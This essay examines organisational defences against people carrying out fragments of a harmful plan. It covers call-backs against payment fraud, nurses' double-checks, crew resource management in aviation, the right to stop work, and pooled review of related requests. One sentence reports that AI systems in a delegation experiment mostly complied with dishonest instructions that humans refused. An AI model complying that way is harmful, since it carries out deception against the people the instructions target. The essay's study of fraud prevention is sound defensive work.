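Stating a purpose doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* describes an exercise with four American battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order with a statement of intent and gave it to four company commanders, who then received two reports of unexpected developments. In one, their company couldn't complete its mission, and in the other, it had finished easily. The battalion commander said how he expected each of them to respond, and later judged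 their actual decisions.

The company commanders' decisions matched their battalion commander's intent in 17 of 32 cases (53%). Three of the matches were coincidences, since the company commander had misread the situation and happened to choose the right action. In three more, the decision differed considerably from what the battalion commander wanted, but he accepted it because the thinking was along the right lines. Without these six, the figure is 11 of 32 (34%). The successful company commanders referred to the statement of intent, while the unsuccessful ones generally didn't. How long they had worked for the battalion commander made no visible difference.

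Shattuck had no comparison group that received orders without a statement of intent, so the exercise doesn't show how much the statements helped. But it does show how easily two honest people can understand a purpose differently, even after a week to read it.

A dishonest planner can also state a purpose, by making up a cover story. Reasons may even make people less careful. In Caspar's disobedience experiment, volunteers who heard a scientific-sounding reason refused fewer orders. Requiring a reason for every instruction would therefore help mainly when the person carrying it out can check the reason with someone other than the person who gave it. For example, someone told that "the supplier has changed banks" can ask the supplier whether this is true.

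### Calling back

Calling the supplier on a number the firm already had makes that check routine. Asking the supplier to read out its account number is safer than reading out the new one and asking if it is right, because a busy person may just say yes.

The telephone number used for the check must also be old enough that the planner could not have supplied it. A planner could send notice of a new number, wait a month, and then ask to change the bank account. Anyone who called the number on file to confirm the change would reach the planner. Changes to contact details therefore need the same check as changes to bank details.

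A call-back can expose a false request even when the clerk suspects nothing. Suppose, again for illustration, that clerks make the required call 80% of the time and that the call exposes a false request 95% of the time. The firm then stops 76% of false requests. The 80% is the weak part of the calculation, because clerks skip calls when they are busy or when the request seems to come from someone impatient. A system that won't release money until somebody has recorded the call should therefore do better than a rule in a manual.

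Support for call-backs comes more from reasoning and individual cases than from trials. In the Kentucky strip-search, for example, one call to a manager ended the hoax. A call-back fails if the planner also controls the supplier's telephone. It also fails if the planner is the person named as giving the instruction, since a director who wants to steal from his own firm, for instance, will confirm what he asked for.

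### A second approver

Many organisations require two people to approve a risky action. This protects well against one dishonest employee, who would have to win over a colleague, but less well against an outsider who has deceived the first approver, because the same documents will usually deceive the second.

On many children's wards in hospitals, two nurses must check a drug before one of them gives it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of them. In 92.5% of these, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as what the answer should be. The nurses checked independently only 36 times (1%).

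The compulsory double-checks were not significantly associated with errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This result is consistent with a moderate benefit, but each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every thousand doses. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check although they didn't have to. They may have checked more carefully because they had a reason to, or they may have been more careful nurses already. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors, and noted that most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

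These results count against the second signature as people usually practise it, but we can infer much less from them about a second approver who has her own information. In the earlier illustration, two people who each have a 10% chance of catching a harmful request will together catch 19% of them if their mistakes are unrelated, and close to 10% if they read the same papers. If the second person looks up the supplier's account in the original contract, her own chance might rise to 60%. Together they would then catch 64%, with most of the gain coming from the contract.

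Even when people have separate information, they may take less care if they know a colleague will check after them. The second approver should therefore record her answer before she sees the first approver's.

### Speaking up and stopping

Airlines have the longest experience of teaching people to question a superior. In 1979, after several crashes that investigators blamed partly on authoritarian captains, NASA held a workshop that led to crew resource management (CRM), which trains crews in communication, teamwork and decision-making. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) traces how CRM grew from advice on captains' personal style into a legal requirement for flight and cabin crew.

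The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter from the agency that investigates American air accidents, covers 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. The agency identified 302 errors, 70 of which were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's mistake. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, although captains fly only about half of ordinary flights.

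First officers had particular trouble challenging captains' omissions. Of 28 poor tactical decisions that nobody challenged, 20 were omissions, such as not abandoning an unstable approach. A first officer has to decide both that the captain is wrong and when to say so. There is no obvious moment to speak, and he may hope that the captain will correct the mistake in the next few seconds. He may also worry that the captain will take a question as an attack on his authority. The GAO, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, cites a 1994 flight approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, on which the captain gave an incorrect order during a sudden change of wind. The first officer did not question it, and 37 people died in the crash.

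Training changes how crews behave. *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness*, a meta-analysis of 16 studies, found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. It is less clear whether training prevents accidents. O'Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, found that US naval aviators thought the training useful and knew its content, but found no good evidence that it had affected the mishap rate between 1997 and 2007. Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews that also couldn't establish that it affects an organisation's safety. Accidents are rare and have many causes, so a real benefit would be hard to detect. Some of the training is also poor. Pollitt and colleagues describe complaints that airlines have reduced it to passive lectures and e-learning, although it is meant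 to teach people to talk to each other.

If the training works, it affects only people who have already noticed something. In the opening illustration, raising the share of these people who speak up from half to all would increase detection from 23% to 41%.

A protected right to stop work goes further than permission to ask questions. Many industrial firms let any worker halt a job that looks dangerous, and managers may not punish workers who turn out to be wrong. To deal with hidden purposes, a firm would have to extend this right from physical danger to possible harm to strangers. The person who gave the instruction shouldn't decide whether work resumes, because someone planning harm could then overrule the objection.

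Some indirect evidence suggests that an explicit right would matter. In Götz's experiment, far fewer people agreed to shred beetles when the experimenter reminded them that the decision was theirs, but they knew what they were being asked to do. The right helps only if someone is willing to use it. A firm that gives routine steps to AI agents may lose some of that willingness, since the AI systems in Köbis's delegation experiment mostly complied with dishonest instructions that people refused. A worker who stops should also have to raise the alarm, which the cook in Kentucky did not do.

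### Putting related requests together

Alertness, purpose statements and speaking up are all meant to make harm easier to notice while each person still sees only a fragment. An organisation can instead let one party see the fragments together. In the opening illustration, this makes the difference between 41% and 90%.

Lain and colleagues tested a simple form of pooling, in which a company collected its employees' reports of suspicious emails. The company detected new phishing campaigns quickly, the workload was acceptable, and employees kept reporting over long periods. Pooling works well here because it needs very few alert people. If a thousand employees receive an email and each has only a 1% chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly will. Pooling doesn't help when a message goes to a single records clerk, because nobody else receives it.

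A reviewer can only notice a split plan, such as the three errands that together track a person's movements, by comparing requests that look different. Rules that screen one listing at a time would pass all three. The reviewer could look for requests that involve the same person or place, or that are paid for from the same account.

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order face a similar difficulty. Many check orders for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but a company that sees only its own orders can't know what a customer has requested elsewhere. A shared system that compares orders across companies could detect patterns that no single company can.

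Joint review can produce many false alarms. The 303 listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample make 45,753 possible pairs, and most things that two errands have in common are innocent. Suppose that one in 10,000 groups of related requests is harmful, and that a reviewer catches 90% of harmful groups but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The reviewer would then raise about 111 false alarms for every harmful group caught. That may be bearable if each alarm leads to a brief question, but not if it leads to a cancelled order or a visit from the police.

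### Which check catches the payment fraud?

The checks would have quite different effects on the payment fraud, which began when a false notice led the clerk to alter the supplier's file:

| Check | What happens | Does it catch the fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Training in alertness | The clerk may remember a warning, but the notice looks routine | Occasionally |
| Stating the purpose | The notice already gives one: the supplier has changed banks | No |
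| Call-back before the change | The real supplier says that its account is the same as before | Yes |
| Second approver with the same papers | The account number matches the altered file | No |
| Second approver with the old contract | She finds two different account numbers | Probably, if she asks the supplier |
| Training in speaking up | Nobody has a doubt to voice | No |
| Right to stop work | Nobody sees a reason to stop | No |
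| Joint review | A recent, unconfirmed change comes just before a payment | It raises the question, and a call answers it |

Only the call reaches the supplier, who knows where the money should go. The second approver and the joint reviewer can find a discrepancy, but a supplier that has really changed banks would produce the same one. So the firm should put the call first and use joint review to find changes that nobody called about. It still has a second chance to check before it first pays a new account.

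A call-back wouldn't have helped the woman who carried a bomb in Ukraine, because she had no known employer to ring. Only somebody who sees more than one of the three errands about a stranger's movements has much chance of noticing the harm.

### Delay, secrecy and privacy

Firms can keep the delay small by choosing what to check. If a firm changes 200 supplier accounts a year and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls take 50 hours a year. Calling about every payment would take far longer and would soon become a formality, as the double-checks on the children's ward seem to have done. In an emergency, even a short delay can do harm, and a doctor who needs a drug now can't wait for a second nurse to look up the dose independently. Planners know this and often claim to be in a hurry, so an organisation has to decide in advance which emergencies justify skipping a check.

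Secrecy is a harder problem, because some people have good reasons not to explain a task. A police force can't tell everyone whom it is investigating, and the government could hardly have explained the work at Oak Ridge to all the operators there. Medical trials offer a partial solution. The patients and often their doctors don't know who is getting the real drug, but an ethics committee has approved the plan, and a separate board can look at the results and stop the trial. Similarly, an organisation could give a worker on a secret task the name of someone outside the chain of command who knows the task's purpose and has approved it. The worker would still have to trust that person, and would need to reach them through a channel she already knew, but anyone planning harm would have to deceive one more independent person.

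A party that sees every request also learns a great deal about people who have done nothing wrong. A reviewer who could spot that three errands concern one woman's movements would hold the same information the planner was trying to collect, and she could misuse it or someone could steal it. An organisation can reduce this danger by comparing only a few details, deleting them after a short time and letting a person read the requests only when several of them match. DNA companies and their customers also have commercial secrets to protect, and cryptographic methods can in principle find matches without showing one company's orders to another. Each of these limits also hides something from the reviewer. If she deletes records after a month, a planner who can wait five weeks between errands will look like three different customers.
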